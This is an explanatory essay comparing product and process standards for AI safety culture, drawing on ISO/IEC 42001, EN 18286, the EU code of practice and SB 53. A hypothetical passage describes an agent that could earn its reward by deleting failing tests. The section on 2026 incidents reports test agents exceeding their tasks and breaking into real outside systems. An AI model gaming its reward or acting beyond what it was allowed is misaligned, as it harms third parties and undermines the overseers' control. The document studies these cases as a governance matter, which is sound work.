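# Process Standards for Safety Culture in AI Development, Compared with Product Standards

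## What product standards and process standards are

A standard is a written agreement that many people can follow. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards institute HZN, gives the usual international definition of a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results". A product standard applies to the result and specifies the properties a system must have or the tests it must pass. A process standard applies to the activity and specifies how an organisation must carry out, check and record its work, whatever system results.

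Product standards can be very exact. The American standard for child car seats is more than 18,000 words long and specifies the temperature at which testers wash the dummies' clothes, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). Process standards are usually looser. Most describe a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage one aspect of its work, such as safety or quality.

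Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make much the same distinction between technical standards and "governance or management standards". They also clarify the term for lawyers, who use "standard" for an open-ended norm ("do not drive unreasonably fast") and "rule" for a precise one ("do not go over 60 miles per hour"). The standards that engineers and managers write are closer to what lawyers call rules.

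### Who writes them, and how they gain force

Several bodies write standards for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint AI committee, SC 42, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes its own series of AI standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The European standards committees CEN and CENELEC draft the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

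Industry supplies most of the experts on standards bodies, and outsiders find the bodies' work hard to follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the bodies charge membership fees, rarely publish drafts and sell finished standards for hundreds of pounds. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this lack of transparency with the European Commission (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

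A standard is not binding in itself, but *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) lists ways that other institutions press organisations to follow one. In certification, an outside body states in writing that an organisation or product meets a standard. Large buyers can also require compliance. A project manager at the US Department of Defense, for example, can cite a standard in a request for bids, write it into the contract and judge the contractor's work against it. Multinational companies make similar demands of their suppliers. Following a standard can also help a company defend against a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums. Governments face pressure under World Trade Organization rules to use international standards in their own regulations, but those rules cover only products and the processes tied to them, not how a laboratory conducts fundamental AI research.

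In the EU, a voluntary standard can acquire legal weight. EU law defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory" (EUR-Lex). But some standards are "harmonised", meaning that European bodies write them to support a particular law. A product that meets one is presumed to satisfy the matching legal requirements, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it above all to Article 17 of the Act, which sets duties for companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

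So the first standard to gain force under the AI Act is a process standard, even though the Act mostly regulates systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that lawmakers postponed the legal duties the standard supports to leave time for the remaining standards. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in other products.

### Cihon's four cells

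Cihon, who wrote at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, sorted standards by whether they govern a product or a process and by why anyone would comply with them.

Companies benefit directly from complying with some standards, which Cihon calls network standards. For example, a phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that can call only its own model, so manufacturers want a common protocol and have no reason to abandon it later. Other standards require a company to bear a cost that mostly benefits other people, as when a factory cuts its pollution, so each company gains by leaving the effort to the rest. Cihon calls these enforced standards because they need an institution to maintain compliance as well as one to write them.

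| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Protocols for Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management that reassures trading partners (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced** | CE marking, which shows that goods meet European safety, health and environmental requirements | Environmental management, with outside certification (ISO 14001) |

Cihon models the standards in the enforced row as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI companies are each considering a testing routine. Running it costs a company 3 units and brings each of the two companies a benefit of 2 units, because accidents become rarer and the public less wary of AI. If both run it, each receives 4, pays 3 and ends up 1 ahead. If only one runs it, that company loses 1 and its rival gains 2. If neither runs it, both get 0. Each company is better off skipping the tests whatever the other does (2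 rather than 1, or 0 rather than minus 1), so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1.

If a certificate brings in customers worth more than 1 unit, and only to its holder, testing becomes the better choice in every case. This works only as long as a company cannot get the certificate without doing the tests, so someone has to check the testing as well as reward it. An enforced standard needs this outside pressure, which can come from regulators, large customers or the public.

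Market pressure can be strong enough to make companies pay for certification. Cihon reports that ISO 14001 certification could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility, yet there were more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. The pressure weakens as the activity being standardised gets further from a sale, and a laboratory's research habits have no buyers to ask for a certificate. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for basic AI research, which would sit in the enforced-process cell, was unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort by the AI community.

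AI standards were already in preparation for all four cells in January 2019. IEEE's drafts included a benchmark for the accuracy of facial recognition (network, product), a method for addressing ethical concerns during design (network, process), a standard for systems that fail safely (enforced, product) and a certification framework for how employers handle data (enforced, process).

### Planning, acting and output

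Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify binding government rules by the stage of an organisation's work to which they apply. Performance-based rules apply to the output and set a result that the organisation must reach or avoid. Technology-based rules apply to the acting stage and prescribe equipment to use or steps to follow. Management-based rules apply to the planning stage and require the organisation to study its own risks and write its own rules for dealing with them.

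A limit on how much Salmonella may be found in a meat plant's samples is performance-based. An order that every plant install a certain type of chiller would be technology-based. The American food-safety system HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) is management-based. Under HACCP, the plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can remove or reduce them, and set its own limit for each point. It must then monitor each point, correct any breach and keep records of all this.

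In their account, the best type of rule depends on what the regulator can easily find out. If it can measure the output, it should regulate the output. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can prescribe a technology. Management-based rules work best when neither condition holds.

Two of these three categories match Cihon's. A management-based rule is a process standard, and Coglianese and Lazer note that other scholars use "process-based" for nearly the same thing. A safety test that a product must pass is a performance standard for them and a product standard for Cihon. The middle category, technology-based standards, includes both product and process standards in Cihon's sense. A requirement that a car maker fit a particular type of brake is a product standard for Cihon, but Coglianese and Lazer would call it technology-based because it dictates a design and not a result.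 A requirement that an AI company run a named test suite before every release is a process standard for Cihon, but it is also technology-based for Coglianese and Lazer, because the company only has to follow a step and need not think about its own risks.

Their outputs also include more than products. For example, a cap on a factory's emissions is performance-based, but it doesn't describe anything the factory sells. Their scheme has no counterpart to Cihon's network row because they assume from the start that private incentives are insufficient and that government has to intervene.

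They also distinguish between making a plan and carrying it out. The Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow their plans. They show that doing the reverse, requiring firms to follow any plans they make but not to make them, can discourage planning. A firm plans voluntarily if the expected payoff from carrying out the plan is larger than the cost of planning. With a 10% chance of discovering a saving of $1 million, the expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of discovering a problem that costs $2 million to fix, and the regulator can compel the firm to act on what it discovers. The expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A rule that compels firms to act on their plans therefore has to compel planning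 too.

### Safety culture

Organisations that plan and follow through can still differ in how seriously their people take both. "Safety culture" usually refers to the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight people in an organisation give to safety when it conflicts with other goals.

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its report on the review meeting after the Chernobyl accident. A second report in 1988 made safety culture a basic principle of management, but neither report explained how to tell whether a plant had it. INSAG tried to explain this in a third report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), often called INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations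 and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants have overriding priority and get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA has since widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records.

INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, which management is responsible for, and the attitude of staff at all levels in responding to it. The framework looks a lot like a process standard. It includes a written safety policy that puts safety above production schedules where necessary, clear lines of responsibility, adequate staff and money, and, in large organisations, an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. The attitude is harder to prescribe. INSAG held that good procedures are not enough if people practise them mechanically, and it expected every organisation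 to react to its description by saying "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for visible signs of the underlying attitudes and added an appendix of questions for self-examination, which it did not intend as a yes-or-no checklist.

In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU asks providers to promote a "healthy risk culture", according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. The request is in the part of the code on systemic risk, which covers the most serious dangers, so it mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

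### An example: releasing a coding agent

A hypothetical company is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and can run commands on a customer's computers. The company has agreed to follow a standard with two clauses.

Under the product clause, the agent may run a harmful command, such as one that deletes files unrelated to the task, in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks on a fixed test set. When a user presses stop, everything the agent has started must also end within two seconds.

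The process clause applies to the company, which may not release the agent until a risk officer from outside the product team has signed a written risk assessment.

A tester can use the product clause to catch an agent that deletes files too often, or a stop button that closes the window while a script keeps running in the background. The test result doesn't depend on how well the company is run or how sincere its managers are. But the tester needs many tasks to verify a low failure rate. An agent that fails 1 time in 100, ten times the permitted rate, would complete a 100-task test without a failure about 37% of the time. The tester would need around 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

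Even then, the result holds only for tasks like those in the test. If none of them involves a live customer database, the agent can pass and later wipe one. Being able to stop the agent within two seconds doesn't help a customer who leaves it running overnight with nobody watching. If the company swaps in a new model a month later, the old result provides little evidence about the new model.

A good risk officer could catch all of these. She might ask who the first customers are, learn that several plan to run the agent unattended, notice that the tests include no live databases, and delay the release until they do. She could also find that the team tested an earlier version. Nobody who drafted the standard had to foresee any of this, and the same clause applies to later models.

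But the clause sets no limit on the risk. The officer could sign an accurate assessment that the agent deletes the wrong files in 1 task out of 50, and the company would still comply. She could also sign the assessment without reading it the afternoon before launch, because the date is public and her manager wants the product out. An inspector checking for the signature would find it in either case.

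Under Coglianese and Lazer's stages, both clauses are mixtures. The failure rate and the two-second limit are performance-based, but requiring a stop function dictates a design feature. The risk assessment is planning, while the signature is a fixed step that a company can complete without doing much of the planning. In Cihon's terms, both clauses belong in the enforced row, since some of the damage from a bad command may fall on people who never bought the agent. The process clause is harder to enforce through the market because a customer can try the stop button before buying but can't easily find out whether the officer read the assessment.

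## The case for process standards

Cihon expected companies to help write product standards for AI without much prompting, because they gain from doing so. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, doesn't want a standard that lets its cars hurt its customers. But basic research has no customers to ask for a safety standard, which is where the case for process standards begins.

The leading labs were not pushing for such a standard when Cihon wrote in 2019. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, and none sat on the British equivalent. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats Cihon's worry and gives a reason why the standards bodies may not start the work themselves. ISO and IEC respond to market need, expressed through their members' proposals,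 rather than setting their own agenda. They are also slow, typically revising a standard only every five years.

### How a standard could change a lab's culture

Cihon also thought that standards could spread a culture of safety and responsibility, and he described four ways this could happen.

A standard sets expectations within a lab. If a lab commits to a transparency standard, an engineer who wants an extra week to document a model can point to that commitment instead of arguing from scratch that transparency matters. By adopting an international standard, a lab also acknowledges that outsiders have a stake in what it does internally.

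The other two ways work through daily practice. Researchers who follow a standard repeat the same steps on every project, and Cihon expected the steps to become routine and the researchers to absorb the attitude behind them. Developers can also build a standard into products and software, so that everyone who uses them encounters it, even a new employee who has never read it.

Repetition is probably the most important of the four mechanisms and also the most doubtful. INSAG-4, a report by nuclear advisers, warns that people can follow good procedures mechanically. A researcher who answers the same safety question forty times might learn to think about risk, or might learn which answer gets her past the question fastest. Cihon cites sociologists of institutions for the four mechanisms, but he doesn't say what would determine which of these happens.

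### A checklist before research begins

Cihon's prototype was a process standard that would require researchers to complete a checklist before starting a project. They would record a precise specification, the measures they had taken to ensure robustness, and their methods of assurance. He took these headings from DeepMind's safety team. A specification states what the system is supposed to do. Robustness means the system keeps doing it when conditions change or someone attacks it, and assurance means people can monitor and control the system while it runs.

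Suppose a researcher is about to train a coding agent by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of tests. Under specification, she writes that the agent should produce programs that do what the user asked. She then notices that her reward doesn't match this goal, since an agent could also earn it by deleting the tests that fail. Under robustness, she considers what would happen if the training computers had an internet connection that nobody knew about. Under assurance, she has to name the person who will watch the run and can stop it. She can do all of this before anyone knows how to build a safe coding agent, and before there is an agent to test.

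In another version, the checklist is part of the training software. The researcher must answer questions about safety risks and how she will reduce them before she can train the model. This makes the step hard to forget, but if the software only checks that she has answered, it would accept careless answers.

Cihon imagined that the checklist could grow into a certification scheme. One standard would define which projects are high-risk, another would set out the practices required at each level of risk, and others would cover monitoring and certification. An outside body might verify compliance by monitoring in real time how a lab's researchers used large amounts of computing hardware.

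These were proposals, and Cihon presented no evidence that they work. He called the safety practices available at the time "tentative and incomplete", but argued that they were better than nothing because many labs with advanced ambitions had no focus on safety. The nearest thing to evidence in his paper is his discussion of ISO 14001, an environmental standard. He credited it with spreading sustainable practices to middle-tier firms, but added that it had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

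### Planning in place of fixed rules

Cihon's argument is about incentives and culture. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a separate argument that regulators can't write good enough technical rules for AI, even if everyone wants them to. They apply Coglianese and Lazer's earlier theory of management-based regulation to AI.

They use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules that prescribe a design, ban a practice or require a set level of performance, which covers most product standards. A road has a known course, and a barrier beside it works without anyone attending to it. They think AI is more like a dog on a walk, which can go in many directions and needs a person holding the leash.

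Coglianese and Crum reason that a general rule works only if the things it covers are fairly similar and stable, and their problems have causes that people understand reasonably well. AI systems often meet none of these conditions. People use the same language model for research, coding and drafting. Developers reconfigure their models and feed them new data, sometimes quickly. A failure can come from the hardware, the software, the data, the training or some combination of these. Coglianese and Crum mention a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists more than 1,000 AI risks.

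A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, a regulator might forbid developers to use race as a variable, but a model could still discriminate by race through postcodes, which correlate with it. The ban could even make discrimination worse if it stopped developers from checking their models for it.

Supporters of process standards want the law to require companies to manage their own risks in a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. A company would document what its system is for, how it could fail and whom it could harm, and then write procedures to reduce those risks. It might also have to attack its own model during training to look for weaknesses. It would keep the plan up to date, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect it. The company would do most of the detailed work because it knows more about its system than the regulator does.

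Coglianese and Crum give the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's AI detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently identify what she was, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum speculate that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing and prevented the crash. A product standard with a night-time test might also have prevented it, but only if someone had thought of that test beforehand, and a review gives another person a chance to think of it.

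The argument applies only partly to frontier developers. Coglianese and Crum are writing about AI across the whole economy, from cancer screening to pizza-delivery robots, where companies differ widely. Frontier developers are few and build broadly similar systems, so a regulator could learn much about how they all work. But their models have open-ended uses and change quickly, so those parts of the argument carry over best.

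### Harm before there is a product

A product standard usually applies when a company sells or releases a product. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an advanced model could cause harm before release if employees misuse it, thieves steal it, or it takes harmful actions on its own.

In 2026, several organisations reported harmful actions by AI systems during tests. One was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access,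 introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It had resumed most of its testing by the start of October.

AI companies have had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a cybersecurity test had tried to hack another company, and Meta disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

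In these cases the danger came from an organisation's own testing, not from a customer's use of a product. A standard for finished products would not have covered the tests, and might have led to more of them, since showing that a model meets a product standard requires testing it. A government could require a model to pass safety tests before a company's own staff use it, but the company would still have to train and test the model first, and those activities need their own rules.

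OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such rules. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before release to outsiders. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Most of these steps happen before the public can use the model.

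The incidents are stronger evidence that development needs rules than that companies should write them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks by 2025, but these written processes did not prevent the 2026 incidents. Some of the remedies are also quite prescriptive. For example, OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, which a regulator could simply require. That requirement would be a process standard, but a technology-based one in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, because it prescribes a step. A defender of planning could reply that few regulators would have known to impose it before the incidents, and that the next problem may need a different rule.

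On 12 October 2026, AISI argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI plans to work with developers on better practices that could later inform formal technical standards. This argument supports the claim that standards should cover development, but it isn't a call for regulation, since AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on frontier developers.

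Ministers announced firmer plans on the same day. They intend to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that voluntary US government guidance from the same month advises organisations to assess the risks before a training run or test and to start only when their leaders are satisfied.

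### When a good process yields a bad product

A company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which management-based rules reduced toxic pollution and foodborne illness, but they write that good results are "never guaranteed".

Supporters of process standards reply, in part, that a good process includes testing the product. The law could require a company to find out, before release, whether its system makes worse mistakes than the people or systems it would replace. The company then uses the results to help decide whether to release the system. OpenAI, for example, reports that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

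They also don't want process rules to replace every product rule. An AI-assisted car brake should pass the same test as any other brake. If a user asks a chatbot how to harm themselves, the law could require it to refer them to a crisis hotline. Rules like these work where the risk is specific and people already know a good response. Developers then use the management system to look for risks that no rule covers.

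A hypothetical example shows how product tests and internal reviews could work together. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous faults. A product test catches the 60 it covers, and a good internal review catches half of the faults of any kind. The review alone catches 50, but together they catch 80, because the review finds half of the 40 that the test missed. If the technology changes and the old test covers only 30 of the next model's 100 faults, the two together still catch 65. If the review exists only on paper, the totals fall to what the test catches alone, 60 and 30.

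Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder, and the process clause in the coding-agent example left that decision to the company. Coglianese and Crum propose varying how strict the requirements are. For instance, a company whose system has already leaked sensitive information might have to monitor it more often, disclose more test results or get a regulator's approval for its management plan.

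They also distinguish between reasons a system might cause harm. If the company and the regulator want the same thing but the system has learned something else, planning and checking should help, because the company has good reason to find the fault. If the company itself has harmful aims, it may plan well to achieve them. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators to ask whether a company's goals match the regulator's. That requires the regulator to have its own view of which outcomes are acceptable, and a product standard is one way to write that view down. Cihon also combines the two kinds of standard. Alongside the checklist, he proposed a standard way to measure what AI systems can do, partly so that safety rules could depend on how dangerous a system is.

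## What current process standards require of AI developers

Current process standards mostly let AI companies decide how much risk to accept. The company has to set a limit, write it down and check its own work against it. The standards differ much more in which records they require and in whether anyone can punish a company that ignores them.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the plan-do-check-act cycle common to ISO's management-system standards. The organisation plans (clauses 4 to 7), carries out the plan (clause 8), checks how well it worked (clause 9) and corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

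| Clause | What the organisation must do | Main record | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the management system covers | Written scope | The scope |
| 5. Leadership | Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities | AI policy | Most of the policy's content |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, select controls, set objectives | Risk assessment, treatment plan, statement of applicability | Risk criteria and controls |
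| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and control documents | Evidence of competence | How much to spend |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Results of each assessment | How often to repeat them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Audit and review results | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Log of failures and corrections | The remedy |

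Clause 6 requires the organisation to first adopt criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The organisation must then identify its risks, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and compare the results with its criteria. For each unacceptable risk, it must choose controls and write a treatment plan. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

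Suppose the company with the coding agent scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts anything up to 9. It gives accidental file deletion a 3 for likelihood and a 4 for severity. The result is 12, so it has to act. It makes the agent ask the user before deleting anything, lowers the likelihood score to 2, and accepts the remaining risk of 8. A rival that accepts anything up to 12 could record the same initial score and ship its agent unchanged. Both companies would conform to clause 6, as long as each applied its own criteria consistently and kept the records.

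The criteria can also mix different kinds of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions. ISO's general standard on risk defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, while safety standards count only the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the broad definition, so the same list can include a lost contract and an injured user. Partly to make up for this, clause 6 also requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, which the organisation must consider when it assesses its risks.

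Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, on matters such as data quality, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. One control is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. The organisation decides which controls it needs, checks the list for any it has missed, and adds others if the list falls short. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each control. For example, a company that builds everything itself might exclude the control on suppliers with a one-line explanation.

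A certificate covers only what its scope includes, so the scope matters as much as the criteria. Amazon's certificate of November 2024 covered four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Microsoft obtained one in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and Google holds one for its cloud business. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had certified its AI management system. A company may limit the scope to the products it sells and leave out the experiments used to train its next model. That would exclude the basic research that worried Cihon, and a customer would have to read the scope statement to find out.

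Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks, and that most of the work on it preceded today's general-purpose models. Organisations normally set a scope by starting from a system's intended use, but what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A company could follow clause 6 carefully and still omit its most serious risk because nobody thought of it.

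### The EU's quality management standard

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, borrows a good deal from ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment in October 2025, marks several clauses as modified versions of ISO's. The text CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026 may differ from the draft in detail.

The draft has a different purpose, though, because it defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO's general quality standard also counts what customers expect. The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. It also decides which systems its quality management system covers, much as under ISO/IEC 42001, but it has less freedom here because Article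 17 of the AI Act still requires a quality management system for any high-risk system it leaves out.

Top management must adopt a quality policy, provide resources, and name the people who run the system and report on it. Someone in a specific role must oversee risk management and approve risk controls. The clause on roles doesn't require this person to be independent of the product team, so at a company that sells a hiring tool, the head of product could do the job.

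The draft requires the provider to keep many records, including test plans and results, changes to each system, investigations of serious incidents and the outcome of every review. The documentation of the management system must be "written for an audience of auditors". A separate clause covers the documents that staff need to run the processes.

Before release, the provider must test each system against a plan that includes numerical limits or other verifiable measures for passing, but the draft doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a general AI standard can hardly set them, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the processes and the kinds of evidence, and that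 separate standards for each sector supply the thresholds. Under this proposal, later product standards would supply the thresholds that EN 18286 omits.

The draft mentions culture once, in a note to the clause on top management: managers "can demonstrate commitment by promoting a culture of responsible use and development". Bisconti and Galisai explain that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The draft also uses "can" for setting up a channel through which staff report concerns, so a provider without one would still meet the clause. If a provider does set one up, the channel should offer confidentiality or anonymity and protect people from reprisals.

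Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that, for EN 18286, the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard covers Article 17. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence, since the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. A company that does not use the standard must show by other means that it meets Article 17.

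### The EU code of practice

A frontier developer's general-purpose model isn't in itself a high-risk system, so EN 18286 mostly applies to frontier developers through products built on their models. The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of these models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a way to show they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

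The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. For the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that goes past the highest tier it has reached so far. Within five business days of approving the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

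The company defines the risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to justify both and add a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. This is stricter than the risk officer's signature in the coding-agent example, because the company must hold back or fix the model if the result is bad, although the company decides what counts as bad.

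Much of what the chapter requires depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary ties to best practices, the state of the art or something better. The glossary defines a best practice partly by what developers of such models accept as one, so the companies' own practices help set the standard by which the AI Office would judge them.

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did without relying on the company's summary. At least once every 12 months after release, the company must review its framework and list any times it failed to follow the framework, with the reasons. It must keep its technical documentation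 for at least ten years after a model's release and its incident records for at least five. It must also keep track of its key risk decisions, but doesn't have to compile them until the AI Office asks.

#### Responsibility

The chapter's eighth commitment covers the organisation itself. It distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement under which a company is presumed to comply.

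| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, with no responsibility for those activities |
| Assurance that the processes are adequate | A party such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body |

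The executives who create the risk have to manage it, and the executive who monitors them has no launch of their own to protect. The coding-agent company's clause was meant to create the same separation by requiring a risk officer from outside the product team. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

Another measure requires management to monitor whether these people get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is unusual in a governance standard, but a risk team can't test a large model without it.

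#### Risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that people with risk responsibilities take a "reasoned and balanced approach". It lists seven example indicators of such a culture. Some are simple acts, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff or the company reminding workers each year of its whistleblower policy. Others concern incentives, the freedom to challenge decisions, and the absence of retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, highlights much the same points in its explanation of the measure.

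Two indicators come closer to measuring the attitudes that INSAG-4 found hard to prescribe. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and are familiar with the framework. The other is that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. These are better evidence than a policy document, but they need interpreting. If nobody has used the channels for a year, staff may have had no concerns, or they may have been afraid to report them.

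The indicators are also only examples. A company doesn't have to run the survey, and the code sets no minimum score. A signatory that did little more than send the yearly reminder would probably fall short of promoting a healthy culture, but the AI Office would have to argue this from the code's general wording.

Later guidance hasn't changed this much. DG CNECT's October 2026 report on interpreting the commitment concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and analyses the culture measure in less depth. It provides a detailed checklist for the responsibilities but only priorities for culture. That may be sensible, since INSAG-4 also avoided a yes-or-no checklist for culture.

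#### Incidents and penalties

The code sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident to the AI Office. The company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has the same deadlines except the five-day one. The code's five-day deadline would apply if a coding agent seriously breached another company's systems during a test. The first report can be incomplete, but the company must update it at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

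Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law. But the AI Act duties it covers are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, directly requires some of the same practices. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The most demanding requirements apply to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

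A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to several topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not specify which thresholds a company should use or how its governance should work.

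SB 53 requires companies to plan and to follow their plans, so it avoids the disincentive to plan that Coglianese and Lazer described. But it still gives a company a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a specific one. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Publication is the main check on this, since it lets competitors, journalists and customers compare the two versions.

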